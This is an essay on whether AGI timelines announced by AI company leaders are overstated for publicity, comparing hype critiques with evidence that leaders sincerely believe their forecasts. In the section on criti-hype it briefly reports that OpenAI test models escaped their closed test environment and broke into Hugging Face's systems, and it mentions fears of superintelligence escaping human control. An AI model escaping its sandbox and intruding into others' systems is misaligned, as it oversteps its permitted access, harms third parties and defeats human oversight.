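# Whether AGI timelines are overstated for publicity, and what that would mean for planning time

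## AGI, timelines and three meanings of "overstated"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for either, but the heads of the largest AI companies say AGI is a few years away at most, and some say it has partly arrived. Critics answer that such statements raise money, sell products and shape regulation, and that the real date is much later or unknown.

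Planners have to act before this dispute is settled. A ministry that needs four years to pass a law and staff the office that enforces it is already late if AGI comes in 2029, but has time to consult, run a pilot and start again if AGI comes in 2045. Rules written in a rush for a technology that turns out to be twenty years off will probably fit it badly. So it matters a good deal whether the announced dates are too early, and by how much.

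### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When AGI arrives under this definition depends on whether "work" includes physical jobs. Nursing, plumbing and harvesting are economically valuable, and a system that can only reason and type doesn't outperform anybody at them. Read literally, then, the definition may not be met until there are good robots. If only desk work counts, the date is earlier. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out new insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

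Other people set the bar at AI that can replace the best AI researchers. This is a much narrower skill, and forecasters care about it because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a still narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A system could reach this milestone and still be unable to do a very different job, such as running a school. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind the forecasting group, thought at the time that the milestone was equally likely to come before or after mid-2028.

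The most demanding milestone is AI that is "better than top experts at virtually all tasks", which is close to superintelligence. In the same group's November 2026 update, every author thought that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would reach the more demanding milestone before 2028. The gap between the two milestones is small because these forecasters expect automated research to speed up later progress. Someone who expects slow experiments or scarce data to delay that progress can accept the 2027 date for the automated researcher and still put the all-round expert decades later.

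By the loosest definition, AGI has already arrived. On an earnings call in August 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that for many tasks one could already speak of AGI, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). Huang also said that the industry hasn't settled what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. Nvidia's showcase result was its agent's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% before Nvidia added a lasting memory and a supervising program. François Chollet, who created the test, objected within hours that Nvidia had cleared the public demonstration set, which is not the benchmark. Huang's qualifier "for many tasks" also weakens the claim, since the G in AGI stands for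 general.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is most useful as a set of probabilities, one for each date. Suppose that at the end of 2024 a forecaster gave the probabilities in the middle column below (the figures are invented).

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | The same forecast once 2026 has passed without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% |
| 2027 | 20% | 11% |
| 2028 | 30% | 22% |
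| 2030 | 50% | 44% |
| 2035 | 70% | 67% |
| 2045 | 85% | 83% |

The forecaster's median date is the end of 2030, meaning they think AGI is as likely to arrive by then as not. Yet this person can truthfully tell a reporter that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used those words in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and added that it could also take much longer. If the quote is shortened to "AGI by 2026", it becomes a claim that the invented forecaster thinks has only a 10% chance of being true. "Could" is consistent with that, or even with a 2% chance. Altman's "will likely" for 2026 commits him to a chance of more than half, but he commits to very little by saying "may" for 2027.

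The right-hand column shows the forecast after 2026 passes without AGI. The 10% assigned to 2026 drops out and the remaining probabilities scale up, so the chance by 2030 becomes (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 44%. If the chance between 2030 and 2035 is spread evenly, the median moves to early 2032. It slips by more than a year even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2026. An honest forecast can therefore slip somewhat, but that does not excuse a speaker who gave 90% to 2026.

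Companies often give dates without probabilities, and some of these dates are targets rather than forecasts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI aims to have an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by early 2028. Altman announced at the company's developer conference that the intern had arrived on time, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. Outsiders can learn from a target what a company is organising itself around, but not how likely the company thinks it is to succeed. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met these targets.

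### What the company leaders say in late 2026

Altman's position is the hardest of theirs to establish. In an interview released in late August, he gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, according to 新智元. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). By mid-November Altman was resisting any date for AGI. When an interviewer asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, he replied that it is hard to draw a clear line, just as one can't say that there was no AGI before and now suddenly there is.

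A clip of that answer circulated as an announcement that OpenAI had AGI. The Chinese finance site 金融界 corrected this in *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026). In the same answer, Altman had said that OpenAI uses its AI to speed up work on the next models but has absolutely not let AI design its own successors without human supervision.

Then, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also told the hosts he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. He may well be right that AGI has no clear threshold, but that makes his end-of-2026 forecast almost impossible to check.

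Amodei avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead, meaning roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields and can carry out long tasks by itself. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. The early end of his range is therefore 2027 or the start of 2028, and he gives no median. In a September interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the "exponential" pace of AI a warning sign and a reason to slow down.

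Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, has given the laboratory's most specific dates for AGI. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He now chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs DeepMind. Hassabis said when he changed jobs that AGI was "close at hand", according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

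Hassabis has shortened his AGI timeline quickly. The Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻 lists his forecasts in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. Between June and October, the midpoint of his range moved about fourteen months earlier.

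Hassabis also has the strictest definition of the three, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. As Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'*, Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which would check whether an AI that knew only the physics of Einstein's day could arrive at general relativity. The definitions probably help explain the dates, since the strictest comes with the latest date and Huang's, the loosest, comes with one already past. Some of the leaders' apparent disagreement is about what AGI means. They all think something most people would call AGI is likely, or at least quite possible, before 2030, and this is the claim that critics call overstated.

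### Insincere, biased or wrong

An AGI timeline can be "overstated" in three senses. The speaker may not believe the date (insincere), may believe it because of self-interest or selection effects more than evidence (biased), or may give a date that is too early (wrong). People switch between these meanings, often within a sentence, although each can be true while the others are false.

An executive who has weighed the evidence carefully and privately expects AGI around 2040 might tell investors 2029 because they will fund the earlier date. If an unforeseen breakthrough then brings AGI in 2029, the date she gave will have been right even though she was insincere.

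Hassabis's October forecast could be sincere and still biased. According to 澎湃新闻, he bases it partly on the work of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also heads. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and was still preparing its first human trial in October. Hassabis sees his own laboratories' results earlier and in more detail than anyone else's, and his reputation depends on them. Selection adds to the bias, because someone who thought in 2010 that AGI was a century away would be unlikely to found a company to build it. A belief formed this way will tend toward early dates whatever the facts are, but it can still be correct, and his inside view also gives him real information.

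Forecasts can also be wrong without a commercial motive. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer with no AI company to promote, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent cases are harder to judge. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit funded entirely by donations and grants, according to the profile *AI Futures Project*. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027. Around the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, so by his own later estimate the scenario's date was too early. By spring 2026 he had moved his median back to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August brought the dates slightly closer again, and with the November revision 2027 looks reasonable after all. Until a forecast's date has passed,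 we can judge only whether the evidence supported it, not whether it was wrong.

The three charges also call for different responses from a planner. If the forecast date is too early, she has more time. If the speaker is biased, she should give the forecast less weight, and someone has to estimate how much less. If the speaker is insincere, the announcement provides very little evidence about when AGI will arrive, so she shouldn't conclude from it that AGI is far off.

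If a planner gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, based on everything else she knows, a company head's claim that it is near may barely change her estimate. Suppose he would make the claim with 95% probability if AGI were coming by 2030, and with 90% probability if it were not, because he profits either way. After hearing it, her estimate should be (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90), or about 41%, one point higher than before. Hype would be evidence of a later date only if companies were more likely to say AGI is near when it is far away than when it is close, for instance because disappointing products leave them in greater need of a story to tell investors. That may be true, but the fact that companies profit from these announcements doesn't establish it.

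## The case that AGI announcements are corporate promotion

Most critics who call AGI announcements promotion can make their case without showing that anyone is lying, because companies benefit from the announcements whether or not they are true.

The accusation that short AGI timelines are self-serving predates ChatGPT. In 2019, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that people in the field had financial and political reasons to believe in short timelines and to repeat them. Some also said that their best evidence was secret, so outsiders could not check it.

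In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that people who define AGI choose definitions that suit their own business arrangements, and that the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before advertisers overused it. In their account, the promise of AGI also helps tech moguls avoid accounting for the billions they collect in private capital and public money.

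### Who is persuaded, and what the company gains

Investors are the audience that can give AI companies the most. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it took in $13 billion in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash, and didn't expect to break even until 2030. A company in that position has to raise money on its prospects. Suppose an investor thinks an AI company is worth $200 billion as a seller of chatbots and $10 trillion if it builds AGI first (the figures are invented). With a 5% chance of AGI, the company is worth 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 200, or $690 billion. If the chief executive can talk the investor up to 10% without changing any product, the value rises to $1,180 billion. The increase of $490 billion is more than twice the value of the chatbot business.

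Talk of AGI is supposed to make customers think more highly of current products. Hanna and Bender say that belief in AGI makes a program that is good at predicting words look able to do important social and economic work. Their examples include California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested that AI could solve traffic and homelessness, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said not to worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Schmidt's is the better example, because he uses a system that doesn't exist to excuse present emissions. But Hanna and Bender's description of the product has become outdated since June 2025. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers and, in a demonstration, formatted a legal contract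 and built a 3D game while handling other jobs. Customers can now have good reasons to buy such a product that have nothing to do with AGI.

Critics of AGI announcements offer little evidence that the announcements attract recruits, though they plausibly could. A young researcher who hears that the most important invention in history is three years away has a reason to join a company now and skip the doctorate. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) mentions in passing that hype mobilises "talent" as well as investment, but gives no example.

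Critics say that AGI claims help companies with regulators in two opposite ways. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 (the Senate removed it that July, 99 to 1). Belsunces Gonçalves adds that warnings of catastrophe let company leaders present themselves as the rightful guardians of a dangerous technology and so shape the rules for it. Both can happen, but if a company is promoting itself whether it asks for less regulation or more, the theory fits anything it does. To make the claim worth testing, critics have to name the rule the company wants and show that it would cost rivals more than it would cost the company. Lobbying records could help them do this.

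Critics also argue that talk of AGI draws attention away from present problems. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) says that the threat of an AI apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves lists biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs as the problems pushed aside. People can worry about extinction and present problems at the same time, so how much attention shifts is an empirical question. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) makes the more concrete complaint that exaggerated accounts of what AI can do have encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready. People who don't know the technology are then more likely to accept its output when it is wrong. If a hospital buys a bad diagnostic tool because of such exaggeration, the harm does not depend on when AGI arrives.

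### Why a warning of danger can advertise power

It seems odd that a company would promote its product by saying it might kill everyone. Richard Seymour addresses this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using historian of technology Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that superintelligence could escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction from AI in the next decade at more than 10%.

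A machine that could wipe out humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, so a listener can dismiss the danger and still believe in the capability. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely deal with your work email. Brian Merchant made the same point in a *Los Angeles Times* column quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, arguing that OpenAI needn't mind scaring people because it sells "fearsome power". The Techdirt article also cites Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported Facebook's own sales pitch, since posts that can swing an election can presumably also sell products.

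There are good reasons to doubt that AGI announcements are corporate promotion. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a company whose microwave cooks perfectly but also paralyses the family that owns it, and remarks that this is not a value proposition. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist, which nobody would take for clever marketing.

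But AGI differs from the truck and the microwave in two ways. First, the power to cause a catastrophe is a sign of a more capable AI, while catching fire is not a sign of a better truck. Second, a truck buyer can avoid the fire by buying another make, but an investor can't avoid extinction by declining to buy shares in Anthropic, since the AI would kill non-shareholders too. The investor therefore has a reason to pay more for the capability and little reason to pay less because of the danger.

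The idea that fear sells is much more plausible for investors and governments than for the public. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI points that way. He found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and the commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Companies seem to sell convenience when they advertise to ordinary customers. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that Altman has expressed regret for making AI seem "scary", which would be strange if fear had been good for business with everyone.

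Talk of danger also helps one AI company compete against another. Seymour describes people who think AI might kill everyone but build it anyway, reasoning that if conscientious developers don't build it with proper constraints, worse people will. By this reasoning, a higher risk strengthens the case for funding whichever company seems most careful.

Seymour goes further and argues that the extinction scenario is confused. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who speak of its "goals" are describing regularities in its output, and the scare comes from treating these regularities as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He may be right about what goes on inside the models, but they can be dangerous either way. A chess program protects its king even though it has no inner life. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed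 that models it was testing had escaped from their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### "Deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves has the most developed theory of why AGI promises stay persuasive year after year. Ordinary hype is short-lived. Someone announces a breakthrough, investors rush in for fear of missing out, the product disappoints, and the money leaves. "Deep hype" is a promise so large and distant that the disappointment never comes.

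1. The definition is vague. Nobody has settled how general "general" is, so an economist can hope for growth, a doctor for cures and a general for weapons. Insulin had a narrow promise, and everyone would have noticed if it had failed.
2. The date is uncertain and can move. AGI is close enough to justify investing now and far enough away that nobody has to deliver this year.
3. Nobody can test the promise in the present. Without an agreed definition or a due date, no result counts as failure.
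4. The money therefore keeps coming, and what it buys makes the promise look more solid. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round ever for a technology start-up. Data centres and better chatbots follow, and people take them as signs that AGI is on its way, which brings in the next round.

The paper's account of vagueness is convincing, but the dates it cites don't support its claim of an "ever-receding" horizon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and two to three thousand days from then is between early 2030 and late 2032. Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These dates cluster around 2030 although the speakers gave them up to fourteen years apart, and Hassabis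 has since moved his closer. Other forecasts did slip or fail outright, but the horizon has not always receded.

By 2026 it had also become much easier to test what AI can do. Outsiders still can't test for "AGI", but they can check whether a model proves a theorem or completes a week's worth of programming, and many of the abilities promised with AGI can be checked in this way. The third step of the argument therefore applies more to the term "AGI" than to the technology.

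A more basic problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves assumes what a critic of timelines would have to show, calling AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible" and citing researchers who think current methods can't reach it. If those researchers are right, every AGI timeline based on current methods is wrong, and showing this doesn't require a theory of hype. But if they are mistaken, all four steps could describe a technology that later arrives. Railway promoters in 1840s Britain made vague and inflated promises, and many investors lost their money, but the country still got a railway network.

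The theory also leaves out that, in September 2026, companies stopped postponing AGI and began to say it was here. A vague definition also makes this easy to claim.

### The contract that turned on the word AGI

Under OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer, large sums depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 to its end.

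| Terms of | How the parties would know AGI had arrived | What would then change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide, according to press reports | Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems would be able to generate about $100 billion in profits, according to press reports | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end; Microsoft would keep access to models until 2032 |
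| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The $100 billion threshold comes from documents that OpenAI gave its investors, which The Information described in December 2024. The figure was chosen because it was roughly the total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, though people often quote it as proof that AGI is really a financial idea. Microsoft was putting in another $10 billion and stood to lose its rights to the technology as soon as AGI arrived. Under the old terms, OpenAI's own board could have decided when that was. The threshold prevented the company from cutting Microsoft off until OpenAI had systems capable of paying its investors back.

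The clause is therefore poor evidence of what either company thought intelligence was or when they expected AGI, though it strongly suggests that Microsoft wouldn't stake its investment on the ordinary meaning of the word. Microsoft used the term more loosely in public. In March 2023, its researchers published a 154-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Kahn notes that critics accused them of hyping GPT-4 for commercial reasons.

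Under the October 2025 revision, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but its declaration would no longer be enough to end its payments to Microsoft. An outside panel would also have to agree, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel agreed, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI thus had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, but the panel was there to stop it from doing so without cause.

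Six months later the companies dropped the arrangement. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder states this directly.

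On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

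This is probably the critics' best evidence. Before April, a declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel of experts, and OpenAI made none. In September, when nobody would check the claim and no payment depended on it, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Astra was new then, and OpenAI called it a generational leap, which could also explain the timing. The declaration OpenAI passed up before April might also have saved it a lot of money, and a company willing to say anything might at least have tried to make it. The episode establishes only that claiming AGI had far fewer consequences for OpenAI in September than it would have had in March.

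### Nvidia's chief and the arrival of AGI

Huang runs a company that sells chips for training and running AI, so he gains when people believe that more chips will bring more intelligence. Besides his qualified remark on the August earnings call, he announced AGI twice in 2026.

The first time was in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed an unusual test for AGI, whether an AI could build a technology business worth $1 billion, and asked if that might happen in the next five to twenty years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang said. He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent. The headline reported AGI, but Huang had defended the claim that an AI might briefly run a company that investors overvalue.

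Huang made the second declaration on 6 September, three days after Astra's release. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reproduces the post. Huang said that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips for training, declared that AGI had arrived, congratulated OpenAI, and added that another 400,000 chips were coming online next. TechSpot's headline covers both occasions: *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

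But eleven days before the post, Huang had played down AGI to financial analysts, telling them that "all of those milestones are kind of senseless at this point". He said what mattered was that AI was doing useful work, that its tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) were profitable, and that more computing power would produce more of them. Nvidia had little need of AGI to sell chips, since it had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier.

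This doesn't fit the simple story that a chief executive says "AGI" to impress investors. Huang gave the analysts an argument about profit, and later spoke to the public about AGI while complimenting a large customer. He could say that Astra changed his mind in between, but a better model is no reason to stop thinking that the milestone is senseless.

### From lying to self-selection

"It's just marketing" can mean at least five things, each with different consequences that someone could check. This section lists them from most to least deliberate.

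- *The executives are lying.* They privately expect AGI much later than they say. Internal forecasts, emails and spending plans should then show later dates, and statements that carry legal liability, as in Anthropic's prospectus, should be far more cautious than podcasts. People who leave should expose the pretence. Coxon did the opposite, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was no marketing stunt. That is one person's word, and it says more about researchers than about chief executives.
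- *They don't much care what the word means.* They use whichever sense of AGI suits the audience. The meaning should then shift while the evidence stays the same. Huang's statements fit this well. So do Altman's from early 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and, at around the same time, told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".
- *They believe what they say but choose when to say it.* Bold statements should bunch up before funding rounds. Belsunces Gonçalves asserts that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles" but doesn't set the two side by side. A fair test would leave out statements made at product launches, because a launch is also when new evidence appears.
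- *Their interests have bent their beliefs.* People with large shareholdings should then give earlier dates than equally well-informed people without them, and their dates should move later after they sell.
- *Optimists chose the job.* Nobody's beliefs have bent, but people who expected AGI in 2090 went to work on something else. Short timelines should then be older than the money and should survive leaving the company. Legg's forecast of 2011 fits, since he made it years before anyone could raise billions of dollars on the word AGI.

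The public evidence points more to careless use of the term "AGI" and the self-selection of optimists than to lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not". The critics' case is harder to refute if it doesn't depend on lying, because showing that an executive is sincere wouldn't disprove it. But it also does less to discredit the forecasts, since a sincere optimist's date may reflect inside information.

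### What a motive can establish

The standard objection is that companies' motives for promoting AGI don't show whether it is near. An umbrella seller has a motive to forecast rain, but the forecast can still be right. The objection is correct, and critics who think AGI is far off need separate arguments about the technology.

But motive does affect how much the announcements should count as evidence, which matters because there are so many of them. The planner who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2030 raised her estimate by only one point when a single company head said it was near. If five company heads say so and she treats them as independent witnesses, she should raise it to about 47%. They aren't independent, since they compete for the same investors and read the same results, so the right figure is lower. Their apparent consensus should raise her estimate by a few percentage points at most.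 To raise it further, she needs evidence that would look different if AGI were far away, such as test results that the companies don't control.

The critics have also shown that "AGI" is too loosely defined to base an obligation on. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and expert lawyers, yet its agreements with OpenAI relied first on a board's judgment, then on a profit figure, then on a panel of experts, and finally on fixed dates that don't depend on AGI. A legislature that writes "when AGI is achieved" into a statute will have the same trouble, and the companies it wants to regulate will be the first to propose a definition.

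## The case that the companies mean what they say

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responds to critics who suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products look powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get smaller rivals banned. He calls all of these stories "clearly false". He argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company to promote are just as worried.

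He also thinks the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone can't control whether they shut out its rivals or shut it down too. But companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies, so this argument is weaker evidence than the record of who said what and when.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't neutral, and he is defending warnings of danger rather than predictions of when AGI will arrive. Still, some of his evidence is relevant to whether company leaders believe their own timelines.

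### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

In October 2013, Dario Amodei joined a debate about AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and often about the dangers of superintelligence. The record of the debate runs to 62 pages. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

By 2017 Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety, in a team that was then just him and Paul Christiano. He feared that companies would race to build AGI and neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Amodei returned to much the same idea in September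 2026, when he called on the whole industry to slow down.

Sam Altman has a similar but shorter record. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

A critic can accept all of this and still suspect exaggeration. Someone may form a belief honestly in 2013, find that it is worth billions in 2026, and then repeat it more often and more loudly than he otherwise would. But the early record does rule out, at least for Amodei, the claim that he made up the fear for investors.

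Showing that one leader is sincere also doesn't show that another is. Alexander's own evidence includes Hedley's recollection that Greg Brockman didn't see how the coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman is the OpenAI president who welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026. Hedley's account is one man's memory of an old meeting, and a person can want money and also believe in AGI. But it doesn't suggest that Brockman talks about AGI for the same reasons as Amodei.

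### Outside experts and people who quit

Alexander's evidence on outside experts starts with a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. It covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

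He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Both began warning publicly about AI in 2023. Alexander says neither had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton did until he quit Google. The third prizewinner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his commercial motive has the same reason to dismiss LeCun's reassurances.

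Critics can answer that academics who work on AI also gain when people think AI is important. That seems right, but it seems a weak objection, because a professor's grant may depend on people believing AI is important but hardly on their believing it is lethal.

Resignations are better evidence, because they can cost employees a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public, but he couldn't have counted on that. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions as well when he left Anthropic, according to Alexander, who says there are dozens of other such cases. Someone who thought AGI was just a story for investors would have had good reason to stay quiet and sell the shares.

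The critics' best reply is that we hear only from some of the people who leave. An engineer who decides that AGI is forty years off and takes a job at a bank doesn't get a television interview. So the resignations show that the people who resigned were sincere, but they are weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

Former employees provide only indirect evidence of what executives believe. Suppose that executives privately thought AGI was decades away, that thirty of the people who left were senior enough to know this, and that each had a 10% chance of revealing it (the figures are invented). The chance that all thirty would keep quiet is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. None of the people Alexander names has revealed anything of the kind. But if only five were senior enough to know, the chance of silence is 59%, so their silence is weak evidence. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo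 refused make silence even more likely.

### From danger to dates

Most of these warnings don't include a date for human-level AI. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, later put the chance of doom at about fifty-fifty "shortly after" AI reaches human level. That estimate is consistent with expecting human-level AI in 2027 or in 2070. Amodei's 2013 fears don't commit him to a year either.

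Outside experts agree with company leaders about the danger much more than about the dates. When Grace's group surveyed AI researchers in 2023, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That's about twenty years later than the dates company leaders now give. The forecast is old, and the researchers would probably give an earlier date today, but Alexander's point about unaffiliated experts largely fails for timelines, even though it holds for danger.

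A warning with a deadline also implies a timeline for building the AI it warns about. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction from AI in the next decade at more than 10%. AI can't wipe people out by then unless somebody first builds a sufficiently capable system, so he must put the chance of such a system above 10% too. If he thinks it would kill everyone one time in four, he must put the chance that somebody builds it above 40%. So if Hubinger means his warning, he must also believe in a fairly short timeline.

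Alexander's argument helps the critics a little on the separate question of whether Amodei is right. Amodei took superintelligence seriously before he joined the industry, when few people in it did. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but it is equally good evidence of self-selection, which fills companies with sincere optimists whether or not AGI is near.

### What Anthropic tells investors

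Before a company can sell shares to the US public, it has to file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the securities regulator. Anthropic's became public in late October 2026. A company is liable to buyers for seriously misleading statements in its S-1, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The law that shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares. An executive who talked up AI on podcasts without believing it would therefore have good reason to tone down those claims in an S-1.

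Anthropic didn't tone down its claims about the pace of AI in its S-1 filing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely, went through the full text in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By his account, the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

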